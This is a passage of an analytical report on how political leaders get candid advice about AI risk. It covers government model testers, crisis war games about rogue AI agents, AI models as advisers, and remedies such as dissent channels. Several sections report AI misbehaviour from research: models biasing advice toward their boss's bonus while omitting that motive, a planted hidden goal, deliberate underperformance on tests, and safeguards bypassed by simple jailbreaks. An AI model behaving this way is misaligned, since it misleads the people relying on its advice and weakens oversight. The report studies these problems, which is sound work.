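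Officials have held back results that would mostly have embarrassed China, as well as ones that might embarrass American companies. Khanna complained that the centre's latest assessments of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. In its own AI Action Plan, the administration had told the centre to study these and publish the results "as appropriate".

Publication also lets people check what politicians say about a test. On 23 July Lutnick played down Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, writing that his team had found it worse than leading American models on important benchmarks. Sacks agreed and said that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop". The same day, the centre and its British counterpart jointly released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a passage that Khanna quotes, the testers found that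 the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Because the assessment was public, readers could see that the model might be dangerous even if Lutnick was right about the benchmarks.

### Moving the testers towards the White House

On 12 October The Information, citing a White House official, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and to Cairncross, who was still the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the report. A senior Commerce official added that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Budd's letter supports this account, because he sent his request of 30 June to them rather than to Lutnick.

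In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not name the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It is unclear whether this was the October plan, a looser version of it or a separate arrangement.

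A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. The June dispute supports this argument, since Fall's office had tested the model but was barely involved in the decision to restrict it. Moving closer to the president might also bring more money to the centre, whose regular budget the Associated Press puts at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Commerce also isn't neutral, because its main mission is economic growth and a bad test result can hurt the companies it promotes.

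Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings the technology industry dislikes. The centre never had much legal independence to lose, because it belongs to a department run by the president's appointee. But a tester who reports to the president's staff every week will know what they want to hear, while one who works at NIST may have only a vague idea. In Prendergast's model, that knowledge leads honest workers to tell their superiors what they want to hear.

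Commerce officials raised a related objection in the spring, when the national cyber director's office proposed putting a large testing centre under the director of national intelligence. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, they argued that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. Clayton is temporarily running Cairncross's old office, so if the October plan went ahead, some of the centre's leaders may now answer to the head of the intelligence agencies, which is close to what Commerce opposed.

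The two interpretations predict different things. If the purpose is coordination, test results should reach the president's advisers sooner, with the findings unchanged. If the purpose is control, the findings should become milder on their way to the advisers, and unwelcome results should take longer to arrive than welcome ones. Congress or an inspector general could check these predictions by comparing the content and dates of the testers' first drafts with those of the reports the advisers received.

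Counting warnings would not settle the question, because a drop might only mean that models are getting safer. Comparing drafts would also miss testers who had learned to leave bad news out of the first draft.

British tests of the same models could help detect that. According to Transformer, the safety documents published by OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. But those tests took place before October, and the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The American centre may also have reported flaws privately. A gap that widened after the move would be more worrying, especially if it widened only for companies the White House favours.

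### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work to CAISSI. The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts, by contrast, mainly advises the regulator that enforces the EU's AI Act.

| | CAISSI | UK AI Security Institute | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Decision of the commerce secretary; no law sets out its duties | Decision of ministers; part of the science department | Article 68 of the AI Act |
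| Appointment and dismissal | The administration chooses the director and can remove him | The science department appoints the director; civil service rules govern dismissal | The European Commission chooses up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms and can replace those who break the conditions |
| Publication | What the administration allows | Selected results, subject to security and agreements with developers | The act does not require the panel's warnings to be public |
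| Power to force a response | None | None | None, but a formal warning lets the Commission use its powers to investigate |

The British institute has close ties to the prime minister and has still published assessments of American models, including GPT-5.5. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. Transformer judges that the institute has more influence across government than the American centre, partly because it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre.

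Britain is an easier case, though, because most of the companies whose flaws its institute publishes are foreign, so a bad result does less political damage to British ministers than it would to Lutnick. The arrangement is also informal. No law requires anyone to consult the institute, and a prime minister who lost interest in AI could choose another adviser at any time.

The EU panel has much stronger legal protection. Its members must be independent of AI developers, declare their interests publicly and take no instructions from anyone. If they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a specific risk across the EU, they can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" that sets out the facts and their reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or test the model, and it can ultimately require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.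 When the panel needs information, it can also ask the Commission to demand it.

The Commission may investigate after an alert, but it doesn't have to. The panel's experts are part-time advisers who don't test every new model, so they may not learn of a danger until someone else finds it. They advise officials in Brussels rather than a head of government. The prime minister of an EU country facing an emergency would probably hear from national agencies first.

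### Effects on decisions so far

Government testers have had their clearest effects on companies. British testers found vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which gave the developers specific problems to fix. Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards in the summer of 2026 after weeks of talks with the American centre. Such work can reduce AI security risk even if no minister reads the test report.

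Examples of a test changing a leader's decision are harder to find. Transformer describes the American centre as only peripherally involved when the government delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. The EU panel has issued no well-known alert, and the Commission gained its full powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026.

Tests of foreign models often come too late to affect a release. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, and the American centre published its assessment on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, cite the centre's finding that it was the most cyber-capable of the models whose weights anyone can download. In their own tests for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.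 The weights were already public, so no government could recall them. The centre's assessment could still help hospitals and banks judge how quickly they needed to fix their software.

In September, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. If CAISSI takes on this new job, its staff may have to tell the White House, which they report to, that a company has broken a promise to the president.

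## Simulated crises and AI models as advisers

Government testers can report what a model does in a laboratory, but no president has yet had to respond to AI agents spreading out of control. Researchers simulate such emergencies with games in which officials and experts play members of a government as a crisis worsens. According to Girven, the research organisation RAND ran 52 of these games in about a year, using nine scenarios. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since put the total in the hundreds.

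### Games about AI emergencies

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a two-hour game about rogue AI agents. In each run, 11 to 14 people played members of a Principals Committee advising the president. The players included former deputy secretaries, serving officials and analysts. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players received options from imaginary staff.

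The game begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, so their aims are unknown.

In every run, the players' advice depended on whether China was behind the attack or the agents were acting alone, and they didn't know which. If China was behind it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If the agents were acting alone, the United States needed China's help at once to lock down networks. It could hardly do both, so the players looked for steps that made sense either way, such as isolating suspect data centres. They also wanted to switch off infected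 machines, but didn't know which ones were vulnerable or whether the government could switch them off.

All four groups recommended coordinating widely with companies and foreign governments. Smith and colleagues record only one group pointing out that the agents would probably have compromised the communications networks needed for this coordination. In each of the other three groups, one person with the right knowledge might have been enough to raise the problem.

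One group in the games consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. Comparing the groups' discussions could in principle show whether a group's make-up matters, but Smith and colleagues pool them, and four groups would be too few for a firm conclusion.

The games are even less informative about loyalty, because nobody plays the president. No player risks a job by objecting, and the facilitator makes sure everyone gets a hearing, which Trump's advisers could not count on in May 2026. Some other games do include a leader, but the person playing that role can't end anyone's career. *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk* describes one such game, in which a dozen people played roles including the president, the chief of staff and a rogue AI.

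*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a human. In the game, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then an American company says it has already succeeded and asks for government support. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's. Those who worried more about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. More information would not have settled every disagreement between them. A president who appointed advisers from only one of these groups would largely be choosing in advance what advice to receive.

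*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in a game about biological weapons, run ten times with 119 people. In the game, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it.

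*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which 15 to 20 senior officials in each of Germany, the Netherlands and France played the cabinet. They had to respond to criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players had no agreed threshold for a national emergency, so they spent time debating whether this was one. They also had no independent way to evaluate the model and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks.

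In this scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. This is the closest these games come to testing loyalty, because a minister who proposed restrictions would also have been criticising colleagues.

Other organisations have run similar games. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, players representing American departments received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI developer. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in July 2026 members of Congress weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks. These games are good at exposing missing plans and facts but much less useful for predicting what a real cabinet would do, partly because RAND invited many of its players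 for their interest in AI.

### An AI model joins the circle

An AI model could also be one of the advisers. In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) asked a group of technology and regional experts to work through a scenario in which China blockades Taiwan. They offered the group a hypothetical AI assistant that would propose military options and explain the likely consequences.

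The experts thought an AI assistant might slow decisions down, although people usually expect AI to speed them up. They immediately wanted to know how the assistant worked and why it made its recommendations, and to check its advice against that of the people in the room. They thought it might reduce groupthink by raising options nobody had considered, but could make it worse if people assumed the assistant was always right. One expert compared using the assistant to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the department with the most money would probably build the best assistant and so gain influence over the others.

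These were experts' guesses about an imaginary system. Other researchers used real models, but mostly to replace people. In *Artificial Instinct* (2024), Jaffer and Jones gave the same Taiwan crisis to a committee of people and to one simulated by GPT-4. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional US-China crisis and found broad agreement but significant differences. Neither design shows how a model changes a discussion among people. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes war games in which people play alongside or against AI characters.

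Government officials already use AI models, though the models have no formal role as advisers. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* reports that the federal government signed agreements for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in August 2025, and that staff use such models for research and first drafts of memos. An aide who asks a chatbot for policy options may pass them to the president in the order the chatbot listed them.

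### Models that agree with the user

AI models are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people who can't check an answer tend to rate it highly if it matches what they already believe. Prendergast's model of yes-men describes a similar problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much, and the company said it had relied too heavily on users' short-term feedback.

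Later research found subtler forms of sycophancy. In *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng and colleagues gave models each side of a moral dispute separately, and in almost half of the cases the models told both sides that they were right. A president and a cabinet secretary arguing over export controls could each consult the same chatbot and feel vindicated. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) also cites work by Jain and colleagues, who found that a model's history with a user can increase sycophancy. If so, an assistant that a leader has used daily for a year could be more flattering than a new one.

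So and Imas studied whether a model's advice changes when it is told only whom it reports to. Across 5,757 trials, they asked eight models how much a fictional company should spend on an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the year's operating income reached $9.8 million. The company was on course to beat that target by $40,000 in half of the trials and to miss it by $30,000 in the other half. Cutting a research programme or postponing a marketing campaign would close the gap but might harm the company in the long term.

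Two sentences in the instructions specified whether the model reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The rest of the instructions, including an order to be objective, was the same.

A model might reasonably recommend bigger cuts when income is falling short, whoever it works for. So and Imas therefore compared the three reporting lines by how much the recommended cut grew when the bonus was at risk. The cut grew by 8.1 percentage points of the budget for models reporting to the chief executive, 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor and 3.5 for those reporting to the board. On a $75,000 research programme, that is an average extra cut of about $6,100 under the chief executive and $3,200 under the auditor. Only the 3.8-point difference between these two can be attributed to the reporting line.

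The placebo was a decision about buying equipment, which under accounting rules would not affect that year's operating income. The shortfall made no detectable difference to the models' advice on this purchase, whoever they reported to. So the models did not become more cautious about all spending when the company was about to miss its target.

The 3.8-point difference is fairly weak evidence by itself, because it is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A follow-up with four models is more convincing. All four reported to the chief executive, but the bonus went either to the chief executive or to another executive. The recommended cut grew by 12.2 points when the chief executive got the bonus and by 4.2 points when the other executive did.

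Five of the eight models recommended significantly larger cuts when the chief executive's bonus was at risk, but OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. By late 2026, all eight were small or older models, so the results may not hold for the models governments now use.

In one trial, a model worked out in its written reasoning that ending the research programme would secure the bonus, and noted that the bonus should not drive the decision. It then advised the chief executive to end the programme because its lead chemist had left, and did not mention the bonus. So and Imas caution that this doesn't prove deliberate concealment. But a reader who saw only the recommendation would have had no reason to suspect a bias.

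A general instruction to disclose conflicts of interest had an uncertain effect, and telling the model to consider everyone affected did almost nothing. Telling it that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence its advice removed about four fifths of the shift in that advice. This works only if someone has already identified the conflict and is willing to write it down.

A leader's private interest is harder to separate from the organization's interest in government, which is one reason a business experiment may not carry over. Anyone can tell a bonus apart from the company's interest, but a president's wish to be re-elected is partly a wish to do what voters want, so a model that took it into account might be doing its job. The models in the experiment could also calculate exactly what would secure the bonus, whereas no formula shows how delaying a frontier model would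 affect a president's popularity. But the effect could be larger in government, because White House staff could give a model much stronger hints than the two neutral sentences used in the experiment.

### Asking several models

A leader could try to correct one model's bias by consulting several. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, the majority of a larger panel is more likely to be right if the models are independent and each is usually right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the leader will also see more disagreement with a larger panel. They count a panel as visibly split when at least two advisers are on each side.

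If advisers independently answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent from the majority in 44 per cent of cases on a panel of five and 89 per cent on a panel of eleven. The majority is right 84 per cent of the time on the smaller panel and 92 per cent on the larger one, so the larger panel gives better advice but looks far more confused. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the leader would still see such a split in about 61 per cent of cases, although the majority would almost never be wrong.

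If each adviser is right less than 80 per cent of the time, a large enough panel is split more often than its majority is right. This happens at 14 advisers if each is right 70 per cent of the time, and at six if each is right 60 per cent of the time. If each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, then as the number of advisers n grows, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ⁿ, and the chance of near-unanimity roughly like pⁿ. The two shrink at the same rate when p = 4q, which gives the 80 per cent threshold.

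A leader who treated every split among advisers as a sign of failure would therefore reject good advice. Narrow majorities are less reliable, though. If 14 advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 94 per cent of the time on average, but only 85 per cent of the time when the vote is eight to six.

Too little disagreement among advisers can be a sign that they are not independent. Five independent advisers who are each right 70 per cent of the time should agree unanimously on only about 17 questions in 100, and when they do, they are right 99 per cent of the time. If the five are copies of one model, they agree on all 100 questions and are right on 70. A leader could not tell the two cases apart from one unanimous vote, but a long run of them would reveal the copies. Sasahara and colleagues call this shortfall of disagreement a "dissent deficit".

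Easy questions also produce agreement, so an analyst has to allow for difficulty before attributing agreement to shared errors. The paper relies on mathematics and simulation, but the problem it describes seems to be real. Sasahara and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kohli whose title puts the value of nine AI judges at "two effective votes". The same reasoning applies to people, so a president whose advisers never disagree about hard questions should wonder whether they all rely on the same source.

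Letting the models confer could make matters worse. In Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), seeing a false consensus among other models led models to give wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly alone. They made fewer of these errors when one other model argued for the right answer, much as a correct dissenter helps a human group.

Like the original theorem, all of this assumes that a question has a correct answer and ignores how serious a mistake would be. If one model out of five warns of a disaster, the leader should hear the warning even if the majority is probably right.

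### Trusting the machine too much

People may also rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how this tendency varies with people's knowledge of AI. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Most then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

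People who knew least about AI changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI recommendations, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more understand its limits. However, changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so these figures measure how much people relied on AI, not how often relying on it was a mistake.

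Horowitz and Kahn chose a task that fairly junior military personnel would do, whereas a president choosing whether to shut down a model has more time and more sources of advice. But the finding has become more relevant since 2023. Officials who use a chatbot daily without knowing how it works probably belong to the middle group, which was the easiest to sway. Models have also become far more accurate, so deferring to them is more often right and people get less practice at catching their mistakes.

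Later research has examined advice from several models. According to Sasahara and colleagues, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found that one dissenting AI adviser made people less likely to go along with the rest of an AI panel, while wider disagreement confused them. An aide who wants a leader to think harder might therefore do better to present one good objection than many conflicting answers.

### Whether a model can be more candid than an official

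The best argument for AI advisers is that a model has no job, access to meetings or reference to lose, so it could tell a president what officials are afraid to say. It could also give a junior aide the same answer it gives the president.

The loyalty experiment counts against this hope, because many of the models favoured their boss even though nobody threatened or rewarded them. A model can't fear dismissal, but its developer can fall out with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that companies which depend on the executive branch will learn to anticipate its preferences without being asked. It also worries that someone could secretly train a model to favour a particular official. Such training would be hard to detect. When researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, auditors found it only if they had access to the model's weights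 and training data.

Political incentives may also favour loyal models over truthful ones. Some of the people around a president want to obstruct him, so he learns to treat unwelcome advice as possible sabotage. He has also won office by trusting his own judgement when others doubted him. A truthful model might persuade him when the facts are clear, but he can easily dismiss its advice as biased on a question as uncertain as the danger of a future AI system.

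A model that never lied would also be awkward for a president. If journalists or members of Congress could ask it whether his policy was working, his staff would want it to give the official answer. Human officials often have to choose between truthfulness and loyalty, and many choose loyalty. A government that can choose its models may prefer ones that give the official answer even when it is untrue.

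That problem is probably easier to solve than it looks, because a model can decline to answer without lying. It could be frank with the president in private and refuse to discuss his policies with anyone else, which would make it loyal in Malis's sense without making its advice worse. The president's distrust of bad news is harder to overcome, because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

Models do have one advantage over officials in that their loyalty is fairly easy to measure. Staff could ask a model whether to delay a risky release, telling it in some trials that it works for the chief of staff and in others for an inspector general. If the advice changes, the reporting line is affecting it. For companies, So and Imas recommend a similar check. The test wouldn't work on a cabinet secretary, who would remember the first question and already know whom he works for.

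## Remedies proposed for AI decisions

Candid advice, from a person or a model, helps only if a leader hears it in time and considers it. Sometimes nobody in the advisory circle holds the view the leader needs to hear, or an adviser holds it but is afraid to voice it or voices it where the leader can't hear. In other cases, the leader hears it and ignores it. Most proposed remedies address only one of these faults. For example, a law that protects whistleblowers won't help a president whose advisers all agree, and a well-balanced committee won't help if it never meets.

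### Missing views

The political scientist Alexander George set out multiple advocacy in 1972, in the *American Political Science Review*. He had collected ways that presidents had been badly advised. Sometimes advisers settled their differences before the president knew of them, and sometimes nobody argued for an unpopular option. George wanted presidents to use the disagreements that already existed between departments. Officials who really held opposing views would argue in front of the president, who would listen like a judge and then decide.

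George thought this would work only if the advocates had roughly equal information, staff and skill in argument. Otherwise the president would learn which department was strongest instead of which was right. The advocates also needed time to answer one another, and the president had to take part, with help from a neutral manager whom George called the custodian. The custodian should lend analysts to the weaker side, find someone to argue for an option that nobody supports, and get outsiders to check the facts that everyone relies on, but should not promote a policy of his own. A custodian in 1950 could have told someone to turn Fermi and Rabi's idea into a proposal that Truman could accept or refuse.

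The usual model for the job is Brent Scowcroft, national security adviser to Gerald Ford and George H. W. Bush. In *National security advisers manage decision-making as advocates or honest brokers* (USC Dornsife, 2025), Gregory Treverton, a former chair of the National Intelligence Council, contrasts Scowcroft with Henry Kissinger, who drove policy himself and often bypassed the usual channels. Roger Porter, who helped run Ford's Economic Policy Board, later wrote a book presenting the board as a working example of multiple advocacy. His account is not independent, and the case for the design still rests mostly on admired examples like these.

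The weak point of this process is its manager, the national security adviser. No law defines the job, the adviser doesn't answer to Congress, and powerful officials can go around him or her. Curlee recounts that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld frequently bypassed the process that Condoleezza Rice chaired under George W. Bush. The commission that investigated the Iran–Contra affair recommended the "honest broker" model in 1987 but advised against writing it into law because it trusted future advisers' integrity. Curlee thinks relying on their integrity has failed. Congress has capped the council's policy staff at 200 but never set a minimum, and by June 2025 fewer than 50 policy experts remained.

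A legal minimum for staff would help with George's first condition, because a custodian without staff has no analysts to lend. It would not make the custodian neutral, and a president could still give a full staff nothing to do. The design also suits some presidents better than others. Richard Nixon disliked having people argue in front of him and preferred to study options alone, so a custodian would have had to make Nixon's advisers answer one another in writing.

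Equal resources are especially hard to arrange on AI because developers hold most of the evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) draws on a meeting of about 80 specialists and officials at the Capitol in September 2025. It proposes that the government build its own capacity to evaluate advanced models. A sceptical official could then cite evidence other than the developer's own tests.

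Congress tried to secure varied advice by law in the year George published his article. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires the membership of outside advisory committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented". A regulation also calls for a written plan to achieve this balance, as the Center for Biological Diversity (2026) pointed out in a lawsuit over Elon Musk's cost-cutting teams.

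The president's science council is a good test of the rule. When Trump re-established it in January 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025) said it would have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government. The founding order said members "shall have diverse perspectives and expertise", according to AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). In March 2026 Trump named the first 13. Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026) reported that only one of them, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. In Trump's first term, eight of the 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* counted at least nine billionaires among the new members.

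The council is more varied than this suggests. Its members sell chips, buy chips, write software and build nuclear reactors, so they could easily disagree about export controls. But the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists nobody from Anthropic or OpenAI, the two developers known to have supported the testing order in May. Mark Zuckerberg, who spoke to Trump shortly before the president called off the signing, is a member, and David Sacks is a co-chair.

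Anyone who sued over this would have a hard time. The act does not define balance, and in a 2008 case about trade advisers, a federal appeals court held that the act gave judges no standard to apply. The government could also argue that balance under the act depends partly on a committee's functions, and that a council on technological leadership needs people who build technology.

A better-balanced council might have made no difference, because the council was only about to hold its first meeting in early November, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 2, 2026* (2026). Zuckerberg and Sacks had reached Trump in May without a council meeting. The act covers groups that give advice together, so it doesn't apply to a businessman who calls the president on his own behalf.

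The law is more useful against secret committees. In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) sued over an Energy Department working group. The group's existence had become public only on the day another agency released a proposal that drew on its work. The department disbanded it the next month, but the group had already delivered its report.

### Fear of speaking

The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats who disagree with a policy can use it to write directly to senior officials, and the policy planning staff must reply. The department forbids retaliation. Diplomats have usually sent only a handful of messages a year.

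One of the first well-known uses of the State Department's Dissent Channel was in April 1971, when Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded a protest by 20 American officials against their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon and Kissinger, who were using Pakistan as a go-between with China, kept their policy and removed Blood from his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged air strikes against the Syrian government, but Barack Obama did not order them. About 1,000 signed a protest against Trump's travel ban in January 2017, and his press secretary replied that they should "get with the program" or leave.

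In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse and asked for a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the message and taken it into account. Kabul fell about a month after the warning, during an evacuation that had started too late for many Afghans. The channel had carried an accurate warning to the right person, so fear of speaking up and lack of access were not the main problems.

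It is hard to find a case where the channel alone reversed a policy. But outsiders mainly learn about leaked messages, and diplomats who have won the argument have less reason to leak. Dissenters can also be wrong, and nobody knows whether strikes on Syria would have shortened the war or widened it. Leaks do some damage too, because a leaked message with 1,000 signatures works as a public petition, and a secretary of state may treat the next private objection as another petition.

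*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), considers how the US government should run a single national project to build AGI, without endorsing such a project. It recommends giving technical staff a channel that tries to resolve dissent rather than one that only reports it. The model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an engineer's objection and the engineer can appeal the panel's decision. Ideally, the panel's members know the subject and are outside the engineer's chain of command.

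This remedy is much better suited to arguments about whether a safety test was adequate than to arguments about whether to race China, which no panel of engineers can settle.

Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a surrogate present the case so that the objector stays anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing channels. The panel may respond less well to a surrogate, as listeners in Nemeth's experiments did to a person they knew was only playing a part. It should help that the surrogate speaks for someone who does hold the view, but the panel can't question that person directly. In a team of six, colleagues may still guess who the objector is.

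Outside advisers face a different risk, because ministers can dismiss them for what they say in public. In October 2009 Alan Johnson, the British home secretary, dismissed David Nutt, a psychiatrist who chaired the government's advisory council on drugs. Nutt had argued in a lecture that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, ecstasy and LSD, and had criticised ministers for tightening the law on cannabis against the council's advice. Johnson said that Nutt could not be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Five other members of the council resigned within weeks.

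Johnson had a point, similar to the one Nixon's staff made about Garwin. A minister will confide less in an adviser who may soon attack the decision. But Nutt was an unpaid academic lecturing on his own subject, and a council that barred its members from discussing their research in public would struggle to recruit good scientists.

In March 2010 the government published principles for scientific advice that protect advisers' academic freedom. Under the principles, advisers should make clear in what capacity they are speaking, and a minister who intends to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair before making the final decision. However, they also include a rule that neither side should undermine mutual trust, which could cover almost any public criticism.

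The principles protect advisers who already have the job, so ministers who dislike dissent can still screen candidates and appoint people who won't express it. In 2019 the criminologist Alex Stevens resigned from the drugs council in protest after ministers turned down a candidate who had criticised the government on social media.

Whistleblower laws mostly protect company staff, but they matter to a leader's advisers because advisers depend on companies for many of their facts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can investigate it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not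 cover an engineer on another team who notices a danger.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support, would cover more people, including contractors. AIP notes that bills Congress hasn't passed by January 2027 will expire, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

Both measures require, in some version, that the danger be "substantial and specific". Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a model will help someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 2,000 lives, but an employer's lawyer could argue that a 2 per cent chance is neither substantial nor specific. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses the same test in the law on federal contractors, and cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The objection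 is that this wording would protect almost any worried employee, including one who reveals trade secrets over a remote danger. Congress could limit that harm by protecting only reports to officials who must keep them confidential.

### Blocked access

The White House removed Collin Burns from the Commerce Department's testing centre four days after he took over. Congress could establish the centre in law, give its director a fixed term, and allow the president to dismiss the director only for misconduct or neglect. The evidence that this would improve the centre's work is weak. In Lewis's research on federal programmes, the advantage of fixed terms disappeared when only the more trusted scores were counted.

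The protection might not last either. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not shield the single director of a powerful consumer finance agency from dismissal. A centre that only measures things has much less power, so its director might have a better case for protection. But in June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, before his fixed term ended and without stating a cause.

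Protecting the findings may be easier than protecting the director. A law could require the centre to send each assessment to the president's advisers and the relevant committees of Congress on the same day, in secret where necessary. Any warning would then have reached both, even if the director lost the job the following week. Developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily, and the requirement might make them less willing to do so. Congress could make testing compulsory, but the president's advisers have been fighting about that policy.

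Another proposal is to attach written dissents to the papers a leader uses to make a decision. A page at the front would state the main objection in the objector's own words, followed by a reply. This would take very little time and prevent staff from reducing a department's firm disagreement to a phrase such as "some officials have concerns". But officials who expect a leak or an inquiry may write objections mainly to protect themselves, and the papers on Iraq's aluminium tubes show that a president can receive a written dissent and go ahead anyway.

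Technical staff in a government AI project would face a longer route to the president. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that certain events trigger a report automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether bad news is worth passing on. Staff would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter. They would also report whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. OpenAI's safety framework set the computing-power trigger at a twofold increase, Anthropic's at fourfold and Google DeepMind's at sixfold. Over a 64-fold increase, the twofold rule would produce six reports, the fourfold rule three and the sixfold rule two.

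The proposal for emergencies is modeled on a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials at once. In its first year, the system cut the average time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Technical staff of any rank could also stop a training run immediately, but would need more senior approval to keep it stopped for longer than about an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks the approval requirement would limit the damage.

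These triggers depend on someone listing the right abilities. Researchers still disagree about which test results would show that a model is dangerous, and a model may be able to perform badly on purpose when it detects a test. A timely report that lists no problems could make a president overconfident.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests a government-wide hub for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence and planning from different agencies. Trump's task force under Jay Clayton already does some of this. A hub would help a warning from one department reach the others, but it could become the only body whose assessment counts, as Israeli military intelligence was in 1973.

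### A leader who does not listen

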